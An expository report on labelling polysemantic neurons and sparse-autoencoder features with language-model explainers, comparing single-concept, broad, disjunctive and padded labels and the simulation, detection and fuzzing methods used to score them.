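# Vague and Disjunctive Labels for Polysemantic Neurons, and How They Are Scored

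## Polysemantic neurons, their labels and their scores

A neuron label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what activates a neuron in an artificial neural network. Researchers use these labels in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally. Since 2023 they have had language models write and grade the labels, because a large model has too many neurons for people to inspect by hand. This approach is particularly difficult to apply to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A short label for such a neuron often names one kind and omits the others, or names a category so broad that it also covers a lot of text that doesn't activate the neuron.

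### What a neuron responds to

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains a block of neurons. The block receives a vector h that represents the current token in its context, and each neuron turns that vector into one number, its activation:

a = ReLU(w · h + b)

Here w is the neuron's list of weights, b is a constant, and the function ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. At each token, the neuron therefore either outputs zero or fires with some strength. Some models use smoother functions than ReLU, and researchers then have to decide what counts as firing. For some purposes, one value per passage is enough. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing polysemantic neurons, treats a neuron as a function from a whole text to a single number. In this report, *unit*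 means anything inside a network that has one activation value per token or per excerpt, since people also label things other than neurons.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them harder to label than a neuron that fires only at the word "blue". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, examined a very small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. No familiar category covers these four things and nothing else. Newer models have such neurons too. *DUNE* (2026) describes three in a small model from Google's Gemma 3 family: one responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related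 passages, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of polysemanticity. The neuron must activate strongly on two distinct concepts, and changing those activations must alter the model's behaviour in ways related to both. Work on labels mostly ignores the second condition. OpenAI, where the best-known labelling method began, acknowledged that its labels describe the input text associated with a neuron's activity, not the neuron's downstream effects.

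Deciding whether two concepts are "unrelated" is harder. Barez and colleagues use "concept" to mean a distinct, reusable piece of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not any human language has a name for it. OpenAI noted that a neuron might be hard to describe briefly because it represents many distinct concepts, or because it represents a single concept for which people have no word. These two cases can look the same to someone reading a page of excerpts. Other cases fall in between, such as another neuron in the Anthropic model that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. One could describe it as firing on half a dozen languages or on one thing, foreign text.

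Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear monosemantic if you look only at the excerpts that activate them most strongly. The neurons' other triggers produce weaker activations.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea using small artificial networks. Suppose that each property corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more at nearly right angles. Most of these directions involve several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several properties. This causes interference, which means that when one property is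 present, others seem faintly present too. Interference is less of a problem if each property is rare, because two of them seldom occur together, and a function like ReLU can filter out some of the remaining noise. In one experiment, a network had five properties to store in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important when the properties were common, but stored more than two, at angles other than right angles, when they were rare.

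Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and a neuron can be polysemantic without it, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it faces four situations, A to D, which are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a network with one neuron doesn't have many non-orthogonal feature directions. Undoing superposition may therefore not remove all polysemanticity.

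The main such attempt is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites the vector x of a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, b is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which direction i is present, which is zero for most i at any given token. The autoencoder computes these strengths in a single step, fᵢ(x) = ReLU(vᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), with weights vᵢ and a constant cᵢ for each direction. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. With more directions than neurons, the same x can be written in infinitely many ways, and the penalty makes the problem solvable by favouring those that use few directions. In their main run, Bricken and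 colleagues trained on activations from 8 billion data points and obtained 4,096 directions from the 512 neurons.

A direction from this set, together with its strength fᵢ, is a *dictionary feature*. It has one activation value per token, as a neuron does, so researchers can label it and grade the label in the same way. They hope each dictionary feature is monosemantic, but neither term of the training objective measures that. The objective rewards faithful reconstruction from few parts, which may or may not match concepts. Bricken and colleagues did not think their features were completely monosemantic, and suspected that some polysemanticity remained at low activations. Barez and colleagues say that a feature in a small dictionary may fire on "bank" in both the financial and the geographical sense, then split in two when researchers train a larger dictionary.

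### Explaining, predicting, scoring

Most later work follows the method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, using the much stronger GPT-4 to write the labels. For a single neuron, the method works as follows.

The researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and pick excerpts where it fires strongly. They give these excerpts and their activations to a language model, called the *explainer*, which writes a label (also called an "explanation" or "description"). InfoQ (2023), a trade publication for software developers, gives a typical label: "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community".

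Next, a language model called the *scorer* receives the label and a set of test excerpts, without the neuron's activations on them, and uses the label to predict how the neuron behaves on each excerpt. In the method of Bills and colleagues, it predicts an activation value for every token, and researchers then call it the *simulator*. In other methods, it predicts only whether the neuron fires on an excerpt. The scorer must not see the real activations, because any leak would let it do well with a worthless label. Bricken and colleagues, who used Anthropic's Claude as both explainer and scorer, say they designed their set-up to prevent such leaks.

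The last step compares the predictions with the unit's actual activations, usually as a correlation or a share of correct answers, and the result is the label's score. People often call it the neuron's score, which is a little misleading because it depends on the unit and also on how well the explainer wrote the label, how the scorer interpreted it, and which excerpts the test used. A low score may mean that the unit has no short description, or that the unit is simple but its label is badly written.

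### How a label can be wrong

To find errors in a label, one must first decide what it means. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) take a label to mean that the neuron fires on every input that fits the label and on no other. They call it a Type I error when the neuron does not fire on an excerpt that fits the label, and a Type II error when it fires on one that does not fit. They found both among the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL. A neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire in a sentence about Thursday but fired in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labeled "color-related words", did not fire on magenta but fired in a sentence about a woman who opened her own bakery.

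Two measures distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the label on which the neuron fires, and it falls with errors of the first type. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers, and it falls with errors of the second type. Bricken and colleagues use different terms for the same pair, which can be confusing because their terms describe the unit rather than the label. They call a feature *specific* if the context in the label is usually present when the feature fires, which means high recall in the sense of Huang and colleagues. They call it *sensitive* if it usually fires when the context is present, which means high precision.

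Good labels make both errors too. One dictionary feature in the Anthropic model responds to text in Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so "Arabic script" is a good label. It still misses the other 19%, and it covers some tokens on which the feature is inactive, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. The size of the error depends on the activation threshold for firing. Arabic script accounts for about a quarter of the tokens on which the feature is barely active, and for 98% of those with an activation above 5.

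It is not always clear what a natural-language label covers. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. They decided that it does, but someone else could decide otherwise and count different errors for the same neuron.

### Four kinds of label

For a polysemantic neuron, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. The labels that people and models write for such neurons fall roughly into four kinds. Suppose a neuron fires only on Korean text and HTTP requests.

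| Kind of label | What it does | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-concept | Names one trigger and omits the rest | "Korean text" | Misses every HTTP request |
| Broad | Names a category wide enough for all the triggers | "text other than ordinary English prose" | Covers French, Python code and much else on which the neuron is silent |
| Disjunctive | Lists separate triggers with "or" or "and" between them | "Korean text or HTTP requests" | None, if the list is complete and correct |
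| Padded list | Lists the triggers and adds concepts that do not activate the neuron | "Korean text, HTTP requests, cooking recipes or song lyrics" | Covers recipes and song lyrics, on which the neuron is silent |

Real labels mix these kinds. For the Anthropic neuron with four triggers, "Korean text or HTTP requests" would be disjunctive and still incomplete, and any item in a list can itself be too broad. A padded list and a broad label both cover inputs that don't activate the neuron, but the list is easier to repair because one can test each item and remove those that fail, while a broad label has no separate part to remove.

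Broad labels have been a known problem from the start. Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. *NeuronScope* deliberately begins with broad explanations, because they are less likely to leave out a trigger, and then breaks them into narrower ones.

The grammar of a label doesn't reliably show how many concepts it names. "Cats or dogs" may describe a neuron for one concept, household pets, while "foreign text" may describe a neuron for six separate languages that the phrase happens to cover. Korean text and HTTP requests look like a clear case of two concepts partly because English has no word for the pair.

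Much of the research on labels bears on one of two questions. The first is which of these four kinds of label get high scores. Researchers choose among labels by their scores and have models rewrite labels to raise them, so the kinds that score well will become common, including broad or padded labels if the test excerpts happen not to lower their scores. The second is whether a high score shows that a unit is monosemantic. It does not, because "Korean text or HTTP requests" could correctly get a perfect score and the neuron it describes would still be polysemantic. Dictionary features tend to score higher than neurons, but this alone doesn't show that each one stands for a single concept.

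## Writing a label for a neuron with several unrelated triggers

An explainer labels a neuron using only a prompt, which contains excerpts, marks showing where the neuron fires in them, and instructions about the label. For a polysemantic neuron, the design of this prompt largely determines whether the label is single-concept, broad or disjunctive.

Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up and labelling units in language models, lists three different labels for neuron 1609 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo, using a prompt in OpenAI's format, wrote "concepts of inclusivity and togetherness, particularly involving all people". Users wrote "'all' after 'of' or 'in'" and "All". If the users are right, GPT-4 Turbo's label is far too broad, because plenty of text about togetherness doesn't contain the word "all". The first user label is quite narrow, even though it contains an "or". Neuronpedia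 shows no scores for any of the three labels.

### Strong excerpts or a spread

According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 only the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in the class notes *Automated Interpretability*, instead report 50,000 excerpts, with twenty shown for each neuron. They also report that high-activation excerpts worked better than random ones. This makes sense for a neuron that rarely fires, because its activations on a random excerpt would usually all be zero.

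A sample of five excerpts can easily miss a trigger. Suppose that 10% of the excerpts on which a neuron fires contain HTTP requests. If researchers pick n of the firing excerpts at random, the chance that none contains an HTTP request is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five excerpts and about 1.5% for forty. Picking the excerpts with the strongest activations can make a miss more likely. If Korean text makes the neuron fire more strongly than HTTP requests do, all five excerpts may be Korean, however common the requests are. The best label the explainer can write from those excerpts is then "Korean text", which names only one concept.

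The same choice can also make a label too broad, because the explainer receives no similar excerpts that don't activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls it a spurious correlation when all the strongly activating inputs share a concept but many other inputs with that concept don't activate the neuron. A July 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop" only after "don't" is too narrow. An explainer given five excerpts that all contain "don't stop" could write either label, depending on whether it took the preceding word into account.

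The obvious remedy is to show excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths. Bricken and colleagues did this with 49 excerpts per unit. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, forty excerpts of 32 tokens each. They compared three ways to choose the excerpts: the strongest only, a random sample of all firing excerpts, and a fixed number from each tenth of the activation range. Labels based on the strongest excerpts were concise and good at ruling out text on which the feature doesn't fire, but they missed many of its weaker firings. Random sampling and sampling from each tenth both gave higher scores on average. EleutherAI had found the same for dictionary features of GPT-2.

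In one example from Paulo and colleagues, showing the explainer excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths helped a lot. Given only the strongest excerpts, the explainer described a feature as "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. Given excerpts from the whole range, it wrote a disjunctive label covering words for "spatial or temporal separation" and "colloquialisms" such as "buff" and "Buffy", the name from the television show. A scorer using the second label was right 93% of the time about whether an excerpt activated the feature, compared with 74% using the first. A list like this may also describe a single category that the explainer has no name for. "Buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" start with the same four letters, but an explainer that looks only for shared meanings would have to list them separately.

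In a second example, using excerpts from the whole range made the label worse. Given only the strongest excerpts, the explainer produced a label about food that mentioned leftovers and eating or serving, and the scorer was right 89% of the time. Given excerpts from the whole range, it produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and "words that signal possession or quantity", and accuracy fell to 54%. Labels that Paulo and colleagues assigned at random typically get 51%. The weaker excerpts apparently had so little in common that the explainer described grammatical features found in nearly all English text.

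With a wider sample, the explainer may find the minor triggers. It can then list them, as it did for "Buffy", or look for a label general enough to cover everything. These were dictionary features, though, and the explainer is presumably more likely to generalise for a neuron like the four-trigger one in the Anthropic model. Paulo and colleagues found that scores rose slightly with the number of excerpts shown and then levelled off.

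### Marking the tokens that fire

Marking the tokens that activate the neuron helps the explainer, because any passage of a few dozen words has a topic, a tone and a grammatical structure, and the neuron may be responding to none of these. Bills and colleagues put each token on its own line, followed by its activation. Lee and colleagues note that this takes four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to follow. They tried plainer formats, such as ordinary text with square brackets around the strongly firing tokens, or ordinary text followed by a list of those tokens. The list format cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

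With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the list format also raised the labels' average correlation score from 0.17 to 0.21. Five of the paper's authors rated labels without knowing which prompt had produced them, and gave an average of 4.3 out of 5 to those from the list format and 3.5 to those from the original. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the differences were not statistically significant. For polysemantic neurons, the shorter prompts may matter more than the scores do, because they leave room for more excerpts and so for more of the neuron's triggers. Most of the models that Lee and colleagues used could process only about 4,096 tokens at a time, and the original format filled more than half of that with a handful of excerpts.

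Labels tend to describe the whole scene when the pictures aren't marked to show where the neuron was active. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of models that process both pictures and text, gives an example. For one neuron, the explainer received five pictures of indoor scenes and wrote "things related to indoor settings or rooms". When the pictures were marked, it wrote "things related to lamps". The first label fits the pictures, but it also covers rooms without lamps.

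Further detail seems to add little once the explainer can see the relevant tokens. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the firing tokens and list their activation strengths after each excerpt. Leaving out the strengths lowered the scorer's median accuracy by only one percentage point. Lee and colleagues found that combining brackets, lists and activation values did slightly worse than the list alone, and suspect that too much complexity makes explainers perform worse.

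### What the prompt asks for

Researchers influence the form of the label most directly through the instructions they give the explainer. Paulo and colleagues ask for a short, concise interpretation that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns" in the excerpts. They forbid "lists of possible interpretations" and allow the explainer to ignore uninformative excerpts. These instructions are compatible for a unit with one trigger, but if a unit has four, the explainer can follow them all only by finding a category that covers everything, which gives a broad label, or by treating the less common triggers as uninformative, which gives a single-concept label.

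The ban on lists was probably aimed at lists of rival guesses, such as "this could be about food, or perhaps about hospitality". The prompt doesn't distinguish these from a single guess with two parts, such as "Korean text or HTTP requests". Explainers sometimes list triggers anyway, as the "Buffy" label shows.

Some of the labels that this prompt produced are very broad. Paulo and colleagues picked a sentence and printed labels for features active on it, without selecting for quality. One feature in layer 0 of Google's Gemma 2 9B was labeled "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers practically every noun. The label for feature 8 in layer 24 of the same model looks padded. It lists logical operators, conjunctions, simple addition, contrast and comparison, but in all three excerpts printed for the feature, it fires on the word "plus". If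 those excerpts are typical, "the word 'plus'" would have been enough, and the explainer listed concepts related to the real trigger instead. The explainer can't test the items when it writes such a list, so there is no penalty for a wrong one at that stage.

Limits on length also matter. In one set of explainer notes on Neuronpedia, the model had to write a label of 3 to 20 words for a unit that fires on Welsh, Gaelic and Breton. The notes list both "Welsh, Gaelic, Irish, Breton" and "Celtic languages and culture" as acceptable. The category "Celtic" fits the triggers closely, so the choice between a list and a category hardly matters here. It matters more for a neuron that *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* describes, which responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. An explainer allowed to write a list could label it "donuts and carrots", but one that has to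 name a common theme would probably choose "food", which also covers soup, bread and rice.

EleutherAI found that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the explainer writes out its reasoning before the label, made labels vaguer because the model focused on irrelevant details. Paulo and colleagues saw no significant gain in scores either. One of their reasoning steps tells the explainer to write down "general shared features of the text examples", which will be very general if the excerpts come from unrelated triggers.

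Some newer methods have the explainer include every trigger, as *NeuronScope* does with its deliberately broad first explanations. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, say that explanations of dictionary features still tend to be overly broad and ignore polysemanticity. They propose a structured format with separate components, so that an explainer no longer has to fit several triggers into one phrase.

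### Several concepts in one short label

Work on image models shows how much an explainer can fit into a label when the format allows only one. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer et al., 2024) describes a method called Describe-and-Dissect. One model captions each of the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then proposes five candidate labels that summarise what the captions have in common.

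Their prompt specifies a label of one to five words that represents "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities between the captions. This allows the explainer to drop a minority trigger, as happens in one of the prompt's two worked examples. The five captions in that example describe four coloured or textured backgrounds and a white windmill with a red door, and the answer given is "multicolored textiles", which leaves out the windmill. In the other example, the captions describe a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman, a red dress, a red Chevrolet and a red spool of cable. The answer given is "red-themed scenes", but a neuron with five unrelated triggers would get the same label if they all happened to be red in the sample.

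Bai and colleagues say that single labels from their method often cover several concepts, through "coordinating conjunctions and lengthier descriptions". Their labels for ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, include "oceanic and celestial scenes" and "animal and human portraits". A five-word label can name about two concepts, so a label for a neuron with four triggers has to omit some of them or name a broader category. Bai and colleagues list neuron 193 in layer 3 as a failure where the label was too broad. The neuron is either polysemantic or has no clear meaning, and their method labeled it "patterned items". They say the method defaults to such generic labels for neurons of this kind.

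The last step of Describe-and-Dissect filters out some overly broad labels. An image generator makes ten new pictures for each of the five candidate labels, and the method measures how strongly the neuron fires on them. A vague label produces varied pictures, many of which don't activate the neuron. For neuron 312 in layer 2, this step replaced "Visual Elements" with "colorful festive settings". Across 200 neurons, it slightly raised the average rating that people gave the labels, from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5.

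The step is much less effective at catching omissions. If a neuron fires on sharks and on guitars, pictures generated from the label "sharks" will all activate it, and the label will look perfect. The method also considers how closely the generated pictures resemble the original ones, which should count slightly against a label that leaves out the guitars.

### Revising a label with counterexamples

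OpenAI tried a similar test on text in 2023. It reported that a little over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, about a third of one per cent, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. One known fault was that labels were too broad. Larger explainer models wrote better labels, but even GPT-4 did worse than people.

OpenAI addressed poor labels by having GPT-4 revise them. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to a label, the researchers obtained the neuron's activations on these texts, and GPT-4 rewrote the label based on the activations. This raised scores, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the gain.

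The procedure works well for broad labels. For the neuron labeled "color-related words" that didn't fire on "magenta", an explainer could easily think to test a sentence about magenta, and the result would give it reason to narrow the label. A missing trigger is harder to find this way. The label "Korean text" gives no reason to test an HTTP request, so an explainer that hasn't seen the second trigger would have to find it by chance. Revision therefore probably narrows broad labels more often than it adds missing triggers to single-concept ones. OpenAI's announcement reports only that scores went up overall, which doesn't show whether this is the case.

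### A pipeline, an agent and human experts

Letting the explainer run its own experiments is the natural extension of revision. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such a system in autumn 2025 and describe it in *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They first looked for faults in the labels that Delphi produced. Delphi is the software that Paulo and colleagues released for their method. It is non-agentic, meaning its explainer reads a fixed set of excerpts and writes a label without testing it.

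Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels for the first 50 dictionary features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B against five criteria, including brevity, clear boundaries and coverage of most of the feature's activations. Nineteen labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, which they attribute to Delphi's reliance on the strongest excerpts and its lack of negative cases. Three were unclear or too long, including one of 89 words that listed days of the week and time ranges for a feature about "temporal information in formal event announcements". Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". If explainers are this poor at noticing spelling, a list like the one with "Buffy" may well hide a single pattern.

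The remaining seven failures involved features that are easier to understand from what they make the model write next than from the text that activates them. EleutherAI describes one such feature in Pythia, a family of open language models. It makes words such as "she", "her" and "herself" more likely to come next, but it fires on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks, which looks like polysemanticity or noise. An explainer that receives only excerpts will give this feature a vague label, even though its effect is easy to describe.

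Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, can do several things that Delphi's explainer can't. It can look at excerpts from any part of the activation range and write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature. It can also write pairs of sentences that differ only in the suspected trigger, and turn the feature up while the model being studied writes, to see how the output changes. In one case, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature, and found that the feature responded to recorded evidence instead. Investigating a feature costs between $0.39 and $1.70.

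On 27 features, the agent's labels scored 81.6% on average across three scoring methods, and Delphi's scored 83.8%. Labels from interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and alter the features' activations, scored 67.6% and were the best for only one feature.

In one of their losses, the human experts wrote a disjunctive label. For feature 1, they listed "so" or "thus" in the phrases "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date", while Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'". The scorer correctly judged 59% of the test excerpts with the human label and 97.5% with Delphi's. An excerpt that contains "so far" fits both labels, so a scorer that applied them correctly would have reached nearly the same result with each, unless the test included many excerpts with "thus far" or "to date" where the feature was inactive. More likely, the scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, mishandled the longer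 description. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications in careful labels confuse the scorer. The human experts added those qualifications to account for weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and look much messier than the strong ones.

The agent had trouble with feature 7, which it suspected was polysemantic. It tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded the label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne improved the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's, because that style scored higher. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both systems.

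Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because some features, including polysemantic ones, have no clean one-sentence description. Their evidence for this is weak, as they acknowledge, because they studied only 27 features from one dictionary and used the same small model to grade all the labels. If that model gives higher scores to short, simple labels, experts would score lower than Delphi even on features they had described correctly. Scores did fall for features that fire on many different tokens. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% when one token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, compared with 76.7% when no token accounted for more than a tenth. This could mean that features in the second group have no good short labels, or that their good labels are too complicated for the scorer.

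Comparing the labels directly shows differences that the averages don't reflect. The agent's labels were usually shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. When the agent's labels were wrong, they tended to be too specific, while Delphi's wrong labels were more often broad and vaguely correct.

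## Scoring the label, and what each kind of label earns

Researchers can give the scorer three kinds of task. In simulation, it predicts an activation for every token. In detection, it predicts whether a whole excerpt activates the unit. In fuzzing, it reads excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A label can score well on one task and badly on another. The mix of test excerpts matters at least as much as the task, because it can determine whether a broad label scores higher than an incomplete one.

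### Simulation

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as the simulator. For each token, it gives a probability to every rating from 0 to 10 for how strongly the neuron should fire, and the prediction is the probability-weighted average. If it gives 0 and 4 a probability of one half each, the prediction is 2. Lee and colleagues couldn't get these probabilities from GPT-4, so they used a version of GPT-3.5 instead.

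The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the neuron's real activations:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / (σₐ σₚ)

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, pᵢ is the prediction, ā and p̄ are their averages, σₐ and σₚ are their standard deviations, and n is the total number of tokens in the test excerpts. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. It doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't matter that the ratings stop at 10 while the activations have some other range. If a label is so vague that the simulator gives every token the same rating, σₚ is zero and the correlation is undefined.

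According to Huang and colleagues, each score comes from only ten excerpts, the five on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for including the strongest. First, most neurons don't fire on most random excerpts. Second, although a polysemantic neuron may have no simple label, they still wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem were solved. The strongest excerpts often involve only one of a neuron's triggers, so testing a polysemantic neuron on them is almost like testing a monosemantic one. That is reasonable for judging the method, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether a label covers everything the neuron does.

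Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding measure, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. The researchers run the model with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the average distance between the model's normal predictions and those it makes with the simulated activations. D(average) is the same distance when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than the average activation scores 0. Omitting a trigger from the label lowers the score only slightly if the neuron's response to that trigger barely affects the model's output. The measure takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

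GPT-4's labels explained more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7%. Explaining half the variance takes a correlation of about 0.71, because the share a prediction explains, after the best rescaling, is the square of its correlation with the actual activation. When Lee and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels for randomly chosen neurons in the same model, using the original prompt, the average correlation was 0.12, and a correlation of that size explains about 1.5% of the variance.

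Lee and colleagues also scored neurons they had picked for having published scores above 0.35. With new labels from GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 simulator, these neurons averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop. Some drop was likely anyway, because neurons picked for their high scores include some that scored high partly by chance in the first test.

Another experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests that the simulator is not the only reason for the low scores. They started from random directions in layer 10's activation space and adjusted each one to fit the simulator's predictions from its label. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could evidently make good predictions from a short label when the unit was one that a short label could describe.

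### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring one dictionary feature on 100 excerpts takes about 105,000 input tokens by simulation, compared with 17,000 by detection and 20,000 by fuzzing. They also argue that simulation emphasises the wrong thing, because a typical dictionary feature is inactive on almost all text and most of the variation in its activation depends on whether it fires at all. They therefore treat a label as a way of sorting excerpts into positives, on which the feature fires, and negatives, on which it does not.

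In detection, the scorer receives the label and five excerpts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. It doesn't have to say which token activates the unit. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use contains a solved example, with a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The correct answers are 1 for the excerpts about a tight end and about tackles and guards, and 0 for the excerpts about a defensive end and about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Tackles, guards and defensive ends are all football positions, so it's unclear whether the label covers football positions in general or only tight ends.

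In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer answers 1 only if every marked token fits the label. In EleutherAI's version, all the excerpts activate the feature. Most have marks on the tokens where the feature fires, and the rest have marks on randomly chosen tokens where it doesn't. This tests whether the label picks out the right words, which detection can't do. A label like "things related to cooking" might pass detection for a feature that fires only on the word "oven", because ovens usually appear in text about cooking. It should do worse at fuzzing when the marks are on "recipe".

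Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading if the two groups of excerpts differ in size. For detection, EleutherAI drew five excerpts from each tenth of the activation range, which makes 50 positives, and added 20 random negatives. A scorer that always answered 1 would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the scorer's success on the two groups:

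balanced accuracy = ½ × (positives accepted / all positives + negatives rejected / all negatives)

Under balanced accuracy, a scorer that always answers 1 or always answers 0 gets 50%. Balanced accuracy is the same as plain accuracy when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, as in the main tests by Paulo and colleagues. Randomly assigned labels also get about 50%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. In those tests, the median detection score was 54% for features of an untrained autoencoder and 74% for those of a trained one.

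Balanced accuracy averages recall and specificity, which is the share of excerpts where the unit doesn't fire that the label correctly excludes. For a unit that rarely fires, specificity can be very different from precision. Suppose a unit fires on 20 of 1,000 excerpts, and its label covers those 20 and 20 others. The label correctly excludes 960 of the 980 excerpts where the unit doesn't fire, so its specificity is about 98%. Its precision is only 50%, because the unit fires on just half of the excerpts the label covers.

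### When the tasks disagree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels by several methods. Fuzzing and simulation scores ranked the labels similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between detection and simulation scores was lower, at 0.44. This makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both test a label on individual tokens, while detection tests it on whole excerpts.

In one of their examples, a broad label passes a test about tokens but fails one about excerpts. The label was "verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone, for a feature that fires mostly on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because...". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits the description. On detection it scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Nearly every English sentence contains a linking verb, so the label is little help in predicting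 which sentences activate the feature.

Simulation can fail for the opposite reason. Another label, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer could easily tell marked pieces of a web address, which fitted the label, from marked pieces of ordinary text. But a simulator has to predict which pieces of the address activate the feature, and the label doesn't specify them. "HTTP requests" would probably have the same problem, even if it correctly described when a neuron fires.

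Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular excerpts. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one scoring method where possible, since each has different weaknesses.

### Measures that miss missing or extra triggers

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses a small example to separate the effects of precision and recall. A neuron fires on pets, and the test set contains pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" has perfect precision and recall. "Animal" also has perfect recall, so it scores as highly as "pet" on a measure based only on recall. A measure based only on precision gives "dog" the same score as "pet", because both have perfect precision.

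The paper turns this into two tests for any scoring measure. The first randomly deletes half of a correct label's matches, which makes the label too narrow. The second adds matches, which makes it too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score both times. Only five of the 18 measures examined passed, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Recall failed, and so did using a mix of the strongest and random excerpts. The correlation formula of Bills and colleagues is therefore sound, but their choice of excerpts undermines it.

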